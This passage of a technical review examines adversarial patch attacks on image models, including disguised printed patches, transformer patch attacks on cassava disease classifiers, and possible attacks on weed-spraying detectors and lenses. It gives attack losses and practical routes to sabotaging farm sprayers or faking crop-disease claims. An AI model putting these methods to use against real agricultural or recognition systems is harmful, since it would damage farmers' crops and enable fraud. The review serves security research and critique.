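The toaster patch was a targeted attack. An untargeted attack is easier because its loop only has to lower the probability of the correct label. This was true of the printed glasses, which three people wore in front of two face-recognition networks in a room without outside windows. When the goal was only to avoid recognition, the glasses worked in at least 80% of the photographs for every pairing of wearer and network, although one wearer needed larger frames against one of the networks. When the goal was to pass as a particular person, the success rates for the six pairings were 100%, 100%, 88%, 88%, 16% and 16%.

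A classifier that only separates weeds from everything else has just one possible wrong answer for each image, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

An attacker also chooses whether to make a patch universal or compute it for a single photograph. A per-image patch only has to work on that photograph, so it can be smaller or better hidden. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021) computes patches this way. Its method finds the area of the photograph that most affects the model's answer, much like Wu and colleagues' method for cassava leaves, then trains a series of image generators, from coarse to fine, to fill that area with a patch that blends in. This approach suits attackers who can edit the image file, but not those who place a printed sticker in a field.

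Glasses are an intermediate case. Sharif and colleagues optimised each pattern over a set of photographs of one wearer, so it had to work across changes of pose but didn't need to work on anyone else. A sticker for one potted plant could be optimised the same way, and would probably be easier to compute than one for a whole field.

### Smooth areas and printable colours

Without further constraints, the loop tends to produce noisy patterns in colours no printer can match. Attackers therefore usually add two penalties to the loss. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes both as standard for real-world attacks.

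The first penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

A camera is unlikely to record an extreme difference between two adjacent pixels accurately, so an attack that depends on such differences may fail when the patch is photographed. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8, while a row with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 has only 0.6, the same as an even ramp from 0.2 to 0.8. The penalty therefore allows a sharp edge between two plain areas and mainly suppresses fine speckle.

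The second penalty is the non-printability score. In the version that Thys and colleagues use, it adds up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour the printer can produce:

NPS(p) = Σ min |pixel − c|, taken over all printable colours c

If a pixel in the pattern is pure green (0, 1, 0) and the nearest printable green is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), that pixel adds √(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.37. The original version, by Sharif and colleagues, instead multiplies the pixel's distances to all the printable colours. Both versions give zero for a colour the printer can match exactly, but a product of many numbers below 1 can be tiny even when none of them is close to zero. With 30 printable colours, each at a distance of 0.6, the product is about 0.0000002. Using only the nearest colour therefore gives the optimiser a clearer signal.

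To find the printable colours, they printed a palette covering a fifth of the possible colours and photographed it. The photograph contained at least 10,000 different colours, which they reduced to 30 to save computing time. They also recorded how the printer changed each colour. Before printing the pattern, they replaced each intended colour with the one whose printed result would be closest to it.

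The full loss is a weighted sum:

L = L_attack + α · NPS(p) + β · TV(p)

If α and β are too small, the printed patch differs too much from the computed one, and if they are too large, the patch is smooth and printable but does not fool the model. Thys and colleagues set the weights by trial. Sharif and colleagues used 0.25 for printability and 0.15 for smoothness, and say they did not search widely for better values because that would have taken too much computation.

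Athalye and colleagues dealt with inaccurate printing in another way. They added random colour errors to the transformations in the average, so that the pattern had to work even when the colours came out wrong. The penalty keeps the attacker away from colours that are hard to print, whereas averaging allows any colour that still works after some distortion. Neither paper compares the two methods, and an attacker could use both.

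### Flowers, sand and other disguises

An ordinary computed patch has garish, jumbled colours that look out of place on a plant. The simplest disguise limits how much the pattern may differ from a harmless-looking starting picture. Brown and colleagues kept their toaster patch close to a tie-dye pattern, cut it in the shape of a peace sign, and report that it remained largely effective.

*Adversarial Camouflage* used style transfer in 2020. The attacker chooses a reference picture, such as moss or rust, and adds a term to the loss that compares the textures and colours of the patch with those of the reference, as measured inside a neural network. The patch doesn't have to match the reference pixel by pixel, so its design is less constrained than the tie-dye version's.

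Another method searches only among patterns that already look natural. Doan, Xue and colleagues, in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, began by training a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 945 flower photographs from the web. A GAN consists of a generator that makes images from random numbers and a second network that is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images more realistic.

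The attack then changes the 128 numbers that go into the generator instead of changing the pixels directly. In each round, it generates a flower, removes the background, pastes the flower into a batch of photographs and computes the gradient with respect to these numbers. It then moves every number by 0.01 in the direction that improves the attack, which is an FGSM step applied to the generator's input. If the search gets stuck, it starts again from a new random flower.

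Flowers found by searching with only 100 photographs produced the chosen wrong label on 94% to 95% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Random flowers covering about 20% of the picture raised the overall error rate only from 21% to 22% without a patch to 25% to 30%, so covering part of the image explains little of the result. When the flowers were printed and filmed with a phone, the model assigned the target label to more than 90% of video frames.

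The flowers caused fewer errors on networks the attackers hadn't used to compute them. A flower computed on SqueezeNet, a small network, caused a larger network to make errors on only 36% of images, not much more than random flowers did. Flowers computed on the larger network caused errors on over 60% of images when tested on other networks.

Doan and colleagues also asked 250 people which patches looked natural. The flowers got 90% of the possible votes, the toaster-style patches 12% and LaVAN 0.4%. In a second survey of 250 people, real flowers scored 97% and the computed flowers 90%. The respondents judged isolated pictures and were not asked to find a patch in a scene, and the team concedes that a flower won't look in place everywhere.

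Patches disguised as flowers had to cover about 10% of the image to work well, whereas the same team's undisguised patches worked at about 2%. In a photograph of a 20 cm square of foliage, those would be stickers about 6 cm and 3 cm across. At 10% and above, a flower did about as well as an undisguised toaster-style patch, so an attacker with enough room loses little effectiveness by disguising the patch.

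GANs can also disguise wearable patterns. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) reports eyeglass frames that were less conspicuous and more robust than earlier ones.

### Matching the ground

Diffusion models offer more control over colour. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image step by step, and a text prompt can steer the result. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (Kong, Liang and Ren, 2024) uses one to make patches that hide cars from drones. The method starts with a picture of the surroundings, adds a perturbation that is zero at first, and runs the sum through the model with a prompt such as "desert, sand, camouflage". The loop updates only the perturbation, which remains as texture while the prompt keeps the colours sandy.

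The table shows one detector's scores on the altered drone photographs. A score of 100 is its performance without a patch, so lower is better for the attacker. The colour difference is between the patch and its surroundings.

| Patch on the car roof | Detector score | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 11.4 | not given |
| Patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues | 4.9 | 56.1 |
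| The same patch, recoloured to match the ground | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| Diffusion patch | 5.5 | 6.6 |

A random pattern covering 30% of each car had already brought the score down to 11.4, so most of the damage came from covering the car with anything at all. The computed pattern lowered the score by only another 6.5 points. Disguising the patch by simple recolouring lost 5 of those points, while the diffusion method lost 0.6. The diffusion method's advantage over recolouring is therefore limited to a small part of the total effect.

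The evidence that people wouldn't notice these patches is weaker still. Kong and colleagues used a heat map from an image classifier as a stand-in for human attention and didn't test whether people noticed the patches. They also photographed printed patches on a toy car. On grass, the detector scored 27.4 with their patch and 30.8 with an earlier one. They attribute the difference to the matching colours, but a gap that small in a tabletop test could have other causes.

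None of these studies tested whether people could find a leaf-like patch in a crop. Green, irregular shapes would probably be harder to spot from a few metres away than a brightly coloured square, because they would blend into the cluttered foliage. They would help much less against a farmer holding a phone over one leaf, who would see the sticker's edges and perhaps its gloss. If the target is a sprayer, the patch only has to go unnoticed by people walking the row.

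Leaf-like patches also need a control that flower-like patches on ImageNet didn't. If a sprayer fires at a patch that looks like a weed, the model may simply have recognized a picture of a weed. Testing an ordinary printed photograph of nutgrass would show how much the computation had added. A picture of a toaster was much less effective than the toaster patch, but that classifier had 1,000 labels, and one with two labels might be much easier to fool.

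### Changing a whole surface

The same mathematics works for an object's entire surface. In the other part of their study, Athalye and colleagues computed colour patterns for three-dimensional models. For any one camera position, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the surface pattern plus a constant, so the gradient can be computed for the surface pattern just as it can for a flat patch. Each round of the computation used 40 views of the object, at least 8 of them new, with varying distance, rotation and light.

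In simulation, the classifier gave the target label in an average of 83.4% of views across 200 combinations of object and label. The team then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle, as intended, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was correct in 2. It labeled the baseball an espresso, as intended, in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was correct in 10. This is good evidence that a surface can fool a classifier from many angles, but two objects are too few to estimate how often it works.

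A living leaf is a poor surface for a patch because it bends, grows and differs from every other leaf. Plant pots, stakes, irrigation pipes and plastic mulch are better because they keep their shape and already appear in the images. Mulch film printed with the pattern would also appear in every frame of an overhead camera without anyone placing stickers, but the attacker would need control of the field or the film's supply.

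In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compute a patch for a stop sign that does nothing until someone projects green light on it or places a traffic cone nearby. The loss has one term for each condition, such as one that rewards the correct label in ordinary light and one that rewards missing the sign in green light. Another term makes the patch resemble the object it sits on. Their analysis suggests that each extra condition makes a working pattern harder to find.

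Jiang and colleagues also average over shifts in colour and brightness. This makes the pattern less sensitive to lighting, but the switch works only if the pattern responds to one particular light. The trigger light therefore has to fall outside the range of ordinary daylight. In a field, that range includes noon sun, sunset and the green shade under a canopy, so green light would be a poor choice.

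## Patch attacks on plant disease classifiers

AgroPatch-AutoStrike, the method that Wu and colleagues tested on cassava photographs, drops nearly all the constraints that make a patch printable. The attacker computes a new pattern for each photograph, pastes it at an exact position, and doesn't have to account for the effects of ink or daylight. Under these conditions, which favor the attacker, four patches covering 2% of the image almost completely defeated the weakest model, but the most accurate model still classified 39% of the images correctly.

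### How one square can sway a transformer

The method targets vision transformers, which here turn each of an image's 196 squares into a list of numbers. In every layer, the model computes three further lists for each square, called its query, key and value. To update a square, it compares that square's query with the keys of all the squares, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights:

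Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If there are only three squares, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an attacker changes the pixels of the third square so that its score rises to 4, its weight becomes 0.84 and its contents dominate the update. A single square can influence all the others this way within one layer. In a convolutional network, each filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels, so the same influence has to spread over several layers.

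*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The attack adds up the attention each square receives from the others in the fifth of twelve layers and targets the square with the highest total. Over 250 rounds, it changes that square's pixels, without limit, to make the model's answer worse and draw even more attention to the square.

In a test on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, altering one square cut the accuracy of DeiT-S, a small transformer, from about 80% to 6%. ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, fell from 76% to 24%. The ranking reversed when each pixel could change by at most 8/255, with DeiT-S at 67% accuracy and ResNet-50 at 51%. Transformers therefore seem to cope better than convolutional networks with faint changes, but worse with drastic changes to a few squares, like those a patch makes.

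The other attack that Wu and colleagues use for comparison is LaVAN, which Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg introduced in *LaVAN* (2018). It uses a square of noise covering about 2% of the image to make the classifier choose a particular wrong label. The classifier gave that label the required confidence in 79% of attempts and ranked it first in 91%. According to *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), the noise usually lies away from the main object, so it doesn't work by covering the object up. The noise couldn't have been printed on a sticker because its values lay outside the valid pixel range. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes LaVAN as an attack in the digital domain, unlike the printed toaster patch of Brown and colleagues.

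### Choosing where to put the patch

Wu and colleagues argue that attention is a poor guide on plant photographs, because the model often attends to leaf edges and background clutter. They therefore adjust each square's attention score A for how much the numbers describing that square vary:

A' = A · (1 + λ(1 − σ²))

Here σ² is the variance of those numbers in the last layer, and λ is 8. A lower variance gives a higher score because the team found that successful patches tended to be on low-variance squares.

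The variance adjustment has little effect on the scores. Wu and colleagues report that σ² usually lies between 0 and 0.05, so the multiplier only ranges from 9 to 8.6. A square with attention 1.00 and a variance of 0.05 scores 8.6, which is still higher than the 8.55 for a square with attention 0.95 and no variance. Variance can therefore change the ranking only between squares whose attention is within about 5% of each other. Raising λ hardly helps, because it increases all the scores together.

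The second part of the placement score uses colour and texture. The team took 1,000 training photographs, attacked all 196 positions in each, and recorded seven features of the squares where the attack succeeded. Two features measure how much the colour varies and what share of the pixels is green, and the other five are standard measures of texture, such as contrast. Most of the successful squares were 85% to 100% green, compared with 30% to 85% for squares in general, so the best place for a patch was usually a plain stretch of leaf. For a new photograph, the program measures each square's distance d from the profile of the successful squares and picks the squares with the highest A' − 0.2d.

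For ViT-B, the largest and most accurate of the transformers, choosing squares by attention alone gave a robust accuracy of 70.1%. Adding variance lowered it to 68.9%, and adding colour and texture as well lowered it to 67.7%. Choosing squares by variance alone gave 71.9%, no better than choosing them at random.

Wu and colleagues also read attention from the twelfth layer, whereas Fu and colleagues prefer the fifth because later layers mix information from different squares. On ViT-B, the choice of layer changed robust accuracy by less than three points, so it matters little in practice.

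### A loss for unequal classes

Mosaic disease, by far the most common class in the cassava collection, turned out to be the hardest to attack. Wu and colleagues designed a loss that is supposed to concentrate on such hard cases:

L = −α · ((1 − p) / (1 + p))^γ · log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct label during the attack. The attacker tries to maximize L. The weight α is larger for rarer classes, and γ is 1.

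As printed, the formula has the opposite of its intended effect. The middle factor is about 0.05 when the attack is failing (p = 0.9) and 0.82 when it has nearly succeeded (p = 0.1), so the easy cases get more weight. The factor comes from a loss for training classifiers, where a low p marks a hard example, whereas for an attacker it marks an easy one. The class weight α has the same problem. With the class sizes in this collection, it is about 0.41 for bacterial blight, the rarest class, and 0.03 for mosaic.

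It's also unclear how the loss could help. If every photograph has its own patch, as the method implies, optimising a patch involves no trade-off between photographs. For a single photograph, L rises whenever p falls, just as the ordinary cross-entropy loss does, so both losses push the pixels in the same direction and only the size of the steps can differ.

The measured gain was three points on ViT-B with one patch (from 69% to 66%) and one point with four patches. But robust accuracy varied erratically with γ: 69% at 0, 83% at 0.5, 66% at 1, 82% at 2 and 67% at 5. A smooth change in the formula shouldn't make an attack nearly fail, then work, then nearly fail again. Something else, perhaps the step sizes, probably caused these swings and may also explain the three-point gain.

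### One patch and four

Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.51% of the 224 by 224 image. The team optimised the pixels for 200 rounds against models trained on 17,117 photographs, with another 4,280 held back for testing. The table gives the percentage of images each transformer classified correctly. "Random" means the program placed the patch at random but still optimised its pixels, and "chosen" means it used the placement score to position the patch.

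| Model | Parameters | No patch | One, random | One, chosen | Four, random | Four, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | 85.1 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| DeiT | 86 million | 71.1 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 28.9 | 25.0 |
| SimpleViT | 22 million | 75.0 | 49.5 | 47.9 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| DeepViT | 27 million | 70.6 | 46.1 | 42.8 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 73.5 | 31.0 | 28.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

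The abstract claims that four patches bring most of the transformers to "nearly zero". This is true of ViT-S and the even smaller ViT-tiny, which fell to 1%. It is generous for the results of 6% and 7%, and wrong for DeiT and ViT-B.

The two large models were much more robust than the small ones. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where altering one square of the image reduced the accuracy of the tiny, small and base versions of DeiT to 4%, 6% and 22%. This matters for farming because phones, drones and sprayers often run small models to save power and time.

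The position of the patches made little difference, and nearly all the damage came from optimising their pixels. With four patches, choosing positions by the placement score gained between one and four points over random positions on four of the models, while on ViT-S random placement was very slightly better. Results were similar for DeiT-S on ImageNet, where accuracy fell to 7% when the attack used one random square and 6% when it used the most attended one.

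The advantage over earlier attacks is also small. With one patch, ViT-B's accuracy was 67.7% under AgroPatch-AutoStrike, 68.8% under Patch-Fool and 69.0% under LaVAN. The one-point lead over Patch-Fool corresponds to about 40 photographs, and Wu and colleagues report no margin of error. The comparison with LaVAN isn't quite fair, because LaVAN has to produce one particular wrong label, while AgroPatch-AutoStrike succeeds with any. LaVAN's 16-by-16-pixel patch also covered only about a quarter as much of the image as in its original test.

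Wu and colleagues conclude that the complicated textures and backgrounds in leaf photographs provide a natural defence against ordinary patch attacks. With one patch, Patch-Fool reduced the accuracy of the base version of DeiT from 82% to 19% on ImageNet, but reduced the accuracy of a DeiT of the same size only from 71% to 58% on cassava.

A simpler explanation is the number of labels. ImageNet has 1,000, including many similar dog breeds, so an image is nearly always close to a wrong label, whereas the cassava model has only five. Attacking a five-label model trained on everyday photographs would help to separate the two explanations. Some of the comparison attacks may also have been badly tuned. The basic iterative method would be expected to do more damage than one-step FGSM, but it did less on six of the eight models.

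### What the accuracy figures count

Wu and colleagues define robust accuracy so that a harmless patch would score 100%. Their transfer results suggest that they instead counted all the images, in which case a harmless patch would score the same as clean accuracy. For the transfer test, they computed single patches on three transformers and tried them on six models. The figures are again percentages of images classified correctly.

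| Model attacked | No patch | Patch made for this model | Patches made for other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.1 | 67.8 | 84.0–84.7 |
| ViT-S | 73.5 | 29.3 | 71.9–72.7 |
| SimpleViT | 75.0 | 45.7 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 73.1 | 44.7 | 51.8–52.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 71.8 | 17.1 | 17.0–17.2 |
| VGG-16 | 75.8 | 27.0 | 28.0–28.1 |

In the first three rows, every patch made for another transformer leaves accuracy 0.4 to 1.6 points below the clean figure. If the baseline were 100%, these patches would have had to fool each model at almost exactly its ordinary error rate in all six cases. It is much more likely that the patches had almost no effect and that the baseline is clean accuracy.

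The figures by class also suggest that all images were counted. Weighted by class size, they average 66% if they count all images and 71% if they count only those classified correctly before the attack. The overall figures for ViT-B with one patch are 66% to 68%. One table conflicts with this because it lists 81.7% for VGG-16 under PGD, which is higher than the model's clean accuracy and so would be impossible if all images counted. But another table lists 61.8% for the same attack and model, so the 81.7% is probably a mistake.

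One patch reduced ViT-B's accuracy by 20% relative to its accuracy on clean images, and four patches reduced it by 54%. The relative reductions were 21% and 65% for DeiT, and 61% and nearly 100% for ViT-S.

### Patches that transfer too well

The last three rows of the table are strange. Patches made for transformers worked as well on ResNet-34 as patches made for ResNet-34 itself, and nearly as well on VGG-16. Attacks normally lose some strength when transferred to another model, and Fu and colleagues cite earlier work that found little transfer between transformers and convolutional networks. All three source models also gave almost identical results, which is odd.

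The transferred patches left ViT-B at 84% or 85%, while patches at random positions with newly optimised pixels bring it down to about 72%. If the team had transferred only the positions and optimised the pixels again on the new model, the transferred patches should have done at least as well as the randomly placed ones. That procedure would, however, explain why the transferred patches match the ones made for ResNet-34.

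If the team transferred the finished pixels, the results between transformers make sense, but those on the convolutional networks don't. Almost any extreme patch in a certain place may disrupt ResNet-34 and VGG-16, whatever the patch's pattern. Pasting random noise in the same places would have tested this, but the study reports no such control.

Some rows may also be mislabelled. The same figures for random and gradient-based placement appear under ResNet-18 in one table and ResNet-34 in another. Wu and colleagues have deposited their code, so other researchers could check which explanation is right.

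Wu and colleagues conclude from this test that the attack is practical when the attacker can't see inside the model, but the evidence for that is poor. The patches hardly transferred between transformers, and the good results on convolutional networks need an explanation before anyone relies on them. An attacker without access to the model currently has little reason to expect one of these patches to work.

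### Which leaves get the wrong label

The attack affected the five classes very differently. Wu and colleagues don't name the model behind their per-class figures, but the clean accuracies average about 85%, which suggests the model was ViT-B. The last column below shows the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the attack.

| Class | Share of images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reported success rate | Correct answers lost |
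|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 12% | 63.1% | 10.2% | 89.8% | 84% |
| Green mite damage | 11% | 68.5% | 39.0% | 61.0% | 43% |
| Bacterial blight | 5% | 56.2% | 40.5% | 59.5% | 28% |
| Brown streak disease | 10% | 70.6% | 52.1% | 47.9% | 26% |
| Mosaic disease | 61% | 96.4% | 86.4% | 13.6% | 10% |

The reported success rates are 100% minus the accuracy after the attack. If the figures count all images, they include mistakes that the model was already making without the patch. This inflates the success rate most for bacterial blight, where the model misclassified 44% of the leaves without any patch. The reported success rate is 60%, but the attack reduced the number of correct answers by only 28%.

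Even after this correction, healthy leaves are by far the easiest to attack. The attack accepts any wrong label, and every wrong label for a healthy leaf is a disease or pest. This would be a false alarm for a farmer, but it is the error a fraudulent claimant needs. On a diseased leaf, the same attack might only replace one disease with another. A claimant who could edit the file and had a copy of the model would therefore have a good chance of getting a healthy leaf classified as diseased or pest-damaged with a single patch.

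Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to class imbalance, meaning that the model learned mosaic disease more thoroughly because most of its training images showed it. The imbalance may also bias the model towards predicting "mosaic" when an image is ambiguous, which is correct for a mosaic leaf. Neither explanation fits the whole table, since healthy leaves are the second most common class and bacterial blight is the rarest. Training the same model on equal numbers of each class would show how much of the difference is due to imbalance.

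It would be useful to know how often the attack makes a diseased leaf look healthy. The paper discusses which wrong labels the model gave, but its numbers don't fit the class sizes. It describes bacterial blight as the most stable class, with 2,320 images still classified correctly under attack, but the test set contains only 218 images of that class and the entire collection only 1,087.

The number would fit mosaic disease, which has 2,631 test images, because 2,320 is 88% of that total, close to the 86% in the table. The class names were therefore probably mixed up. According to the same passage, 136 mosaic images were classified as "healthy" under attack, but if the names are wrong, those images may have belonged to another class.

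### From the image file to a leaf

The study's closest equivalent to a simulated physical test is a set of small changes to the finished patch. The team rotated it by 15 degrees in either direction, resized it to 0.8 or 1.2 times its original size, or raised or lowered its brightness by 20%. They then pasted it back in the same place and left the rest of the photograph unchanged.

With AgroPatch-AutoStrike on ViT-B, robust accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.7% after rotation and 71.5% after resizing, but barely changed after the brightness change (67.2%). Clean accuracy was 85.1%, so rotation reversed 29% of the accuracy loss and resizing 22%. LaVAN lost about half of its effect under either rotation or resizing, so AgroPatch-AutoStrike held up better. However, the 15-degree rotation is small for a leaf in the wind, and the test changed only one condition at a time.

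Pasting the patch back in the same place also kept it aligned with the transformer's grid, where each patch fills exactly one of the 196 squares. A sticker on a leaf would land anywhere. A 16-pixel patch can sit in 256 positions relative to the grid, counting in whole pixels, and only one lines up with the squares. In the others, the pattern spans two or four squares, each of which also contains some leaf. The cassava software crops each photograph at random, so the grid could fall differently on the same photograph if someone processed it twice.

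Fu and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem. They computed a pattern for the centre square of a photograph and moved it to other squares on the grid. It was still noticeably effective on neighbouring squares but worked poorly further away. An attacker could prepare for such shifts by averaging over positions, as the makers of printed patches do, but AgroPatch-AutoStrike does not do this.

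A physical copy of the patch would also be tiny. The patch is 16 pixels wide, or 2% of the width of the original 800-pixel photograph. If the photograph showed a 40 cm width of foliage, the sticker would be 8 mm across, and each pixel of its pattern would be half a millimetre wide. The attack could work only if the camera recorded that detail sharply.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They list printing quality, camera distance, viewing angle, leaf motion, changing light and occlusion among the factors their digital tests don't cover. Because the attack needs access to the model's internals, they consider it a way to find a model's worst case rather than a complete attack on a working system. As next steps, they propose printed patches, universal patches for each disease, tests on other image collections, and defences.

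### Other studies of plant disease models

Only one patch attack on a plant disease model seems to exist. Work on defences, such as that of Bappi and colleagues, has also focused on whole-image perturbations. *Enhancing detection of common bean diseases* describes a vision transformer that was trained partly on images altered with FGSM and reached 99.4% accuracy on bean rust and anthracnose.

This kind of training may do little against patches. Fu and colleagues trained the tiny version of DeiT on ImageNet images altered by a fast one-step method. Its accuracy under PGD with a limit of 2/255 rose from almost nothing to 42%. Its accuracy against one adversarial patch rose from 4% to 22%, but against four patches it was still below 1%. Nobody has published the same test on a plant model, so the bean model's resistance to patches is unknown.

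## Attacking weed detectors from the plant, the soil or the lens

An attacker has to change one label per photograph to fool a cassava classifier, while a weed detector outputs a list of boxes for each image and the attacker has to control every box that matters. Nobody appears to have published a patch attack on a weed detector, a fruit detector or a model that segments crops and weeds. It is less clear whether anyone has tried one on the crop-row detectors that steer some machines. The closest evidence is on detectors of road signs and everyday objects.

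### From candidate boxes to an open nozzle

Many weed detectors belong to the YOLO family, which divides the image into a grid and proposes boxes in each cell. In YOLOv5, every box has an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains any object, and a class score for each label, such as "weed" or "crop". The objectness score multiplied by a class score gives the confidence for that label. The software discards boxes below a set confidence threshold, and where several boxes overlap on the same plant, it keeps only the most confident. The sprayer then maps each remaining weed box to a position on the ground and opens the nozzle that passes over it.

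Suppose a weed has an objectness of 0.80 and a weed score of 0.90, so its confidence is their product, 0.72. With a threshold of 0.40, the nozzle opens. If a patch lowers the two scores to 0.62 and 0.50, the confidence falls to 0.31 and the nozzle stays shut, even though neither score is near zero.

A detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same weed. If a patch lowers the highest-scoring box to 0.31 but leaves another at 0.66, the nozzle still opens. This is one reason for Sharma and colleagues' finding that patches made for classifiers usually fail on detectors.

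### Hiding, inventing and relabelling weeds

To hide weeds, the attacker computes the patch as usual but changes the loss. For a YOLO detector it can be:

L_hide = P(objectness) × P(weed)

The attacker minimises the product of objectness and the class score for every candidate box on the weed, or at least for the most confident one. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) used this method to hide stop signs in *The Translucent Patch*. In their early experiments, lowering either score alone did not work adequately. They also added a term that pushes the predicted box away from the object's true position. A misplaced box could help the attacker as much as a missing one if it made a sprayer open the wrong nozzle.

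To create a false weed, the attacker picks a spot and raises the same product there. This is easier in principle than hiding a weed because only one box has to exceed the threshold. The printed patches used to test *PAD* are of this kind. They come from *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, according to *Segment and Complete* (2021). Those patches target ten object classes, whereas on a farm the target would be "weed".

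The third option is to swap labels. The attacker leaves the objectness at 0.80 but lowers the weed score to 0.10 and raises the crop score to 0.85. The detector still outputs the box, but labels it as a crop plant with a confidence of 0.68, so the sprayer doesn't spray it. This only works if the detector has a crop label. If "weed" is the only label, the attacker can only hide weeds or create false weed detections.

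The opposite swap, making a detector label crop as weed, matters most on machines that don't spray, because a herbicide-tolerant crop survives being sprayed by mistake but not being cut. *Assessing the Capability of YOLO- and Transformer-based Object Detectors* (2025) describes the Robovator, which uses machine learning to move blades between the plants within a row, and a hoe with hydraulic blades guided by image processing. If a hoe cuts everything it doesn't recognise as crop, the attacker only needs to hide the crop plant from the detector, not make it look like a weed.

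### When the model labels pixels

A segmentation model labels pixels instead of drawing boxes, so the attacker lowers the probability of "weed" averaged over all the weed's pixels, most of which the patch doesn't cover. The number of labels that have to change depends on the rule that opens the nozzle. If it opens when at least 100 pixels in its strip are labelled "weed", the attacker has to change more than 300 labels to hide a weed of 400 pixels, but only 100 to create a false weed, which a patch of 10 by 10 pixels could supply on its own surface.

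*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with the pixels whose labels the model is least sure of, since those are easier to change, and spreads the perturbation from there to the more confident ones. In a field, the uncertain pixels would probably lie along the edges where weed and crop leaves touch. The attack isn't a patch, so it shows only how an attacker might choose which labels to target first.

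Results from classifiers may be a poor guide here. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that some accepted observations about model size and iterative attacks did not hold for segmentation. The larger cassava classifiers were harder to fool, but a larger segmentation model might not be. The paper also found that processing the image at several scales weakened attacks, but most of that protection disappeared when the attacker allowed for the rescaling.

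### A sticker on a plant or on the soil

A sticker on a plant affects only the frames that contain it. An attacker would generally need a separate sticker for each weed, a limitation that Zolfi and colleagues point out for all patches placed on objects. Weed seedlings are also small, so a sticker large enough to carry a useful pattern might cover the whole plant. In that case, a piece of brown card would hide the plant just as well and would also keep the herbicide off its leaves.

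A patch on the soil could affect several plants at once, because a deep network's output for one box also depends on the pixels around it. But the effect has a limited reach. Sharma and colleagues report that printed patches worked less well on objects farther away, and that larger patches worked better. Nobody has measured how far the effect reaches under a boom-mounted camera. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found printed patches far harder to use in overhead desert scenes than in the settings of earlier tests.

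A sprayer's camera stays at roughly the same height, so the attacker knows how large the patch will appear, but a drone may fly at different heights. *The Vanishing-Truth Patch* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single patch optimised to keep hiding objects in aerial images as their apparent size changes.

A moving camera usually photographs the same weed more than once. Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues collected a few hundred thousand training images for AutoWeed in about an hour, or more than 60 a second across all the cameras. If a sprayer working at a similar rate fires whenever it detects a weed in any frame, a patch that hides the weed has to work in every frame. With a 90% success rate per frame and five independent frames, it would hide the weed in all five only 59% of the time. A patch that creates a false weed has to work only once, so a 20% success rate per frame would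 open the nozzle 67% of the time. Successive frames look much alike, so the real figures would be closer to 90% and 20%, but repetition would still make hiding a weed harder and creating a false one easier.

### A sticker on the lens

A mark on a camera lens affects every frame and doesn't need to touch a plant. Three studies have tested printed or coloured lens patches, but none tested them on farm equipment.

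| Study | Model attacked | What the camera filmed | Success | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-50, a classifier | Keyboard, street sign, mug | Chosen wrong label in 43–61% of frames | None reported for the video test |
| Zolfi and colleagues | YOLOv5, a detector | Driving videos on a computer screen | 42% of stop signs hidden | Random shapes hid 21% |
| Tiliwalidi and colleagues | YOLOv5 retrained on Chinese road signs | Road signs indoors and outdoors | 78% and 96% indoors, about 83% outdoors | None reported for the printed test |

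The idea goes back to Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*. A camera can't focus on something that touches its lens, so a small opaque dot on the lens becomes a large, blurred, translucent spot in the image. Each pixel under the spot is a mixture:

x' = (1 − α) · x + α · γ

Here x is the original brightness, γ is the dot's colour and α is the dot's opacity at that pixel, which decreases towards the edge. If a pixel has a red value of 0.5 and lies under a pure red dot with an opacity of 0.3, its new red value is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot only makes the spot more transparent, so the detailed patterns used on cassava leaves are impossible on a lens.

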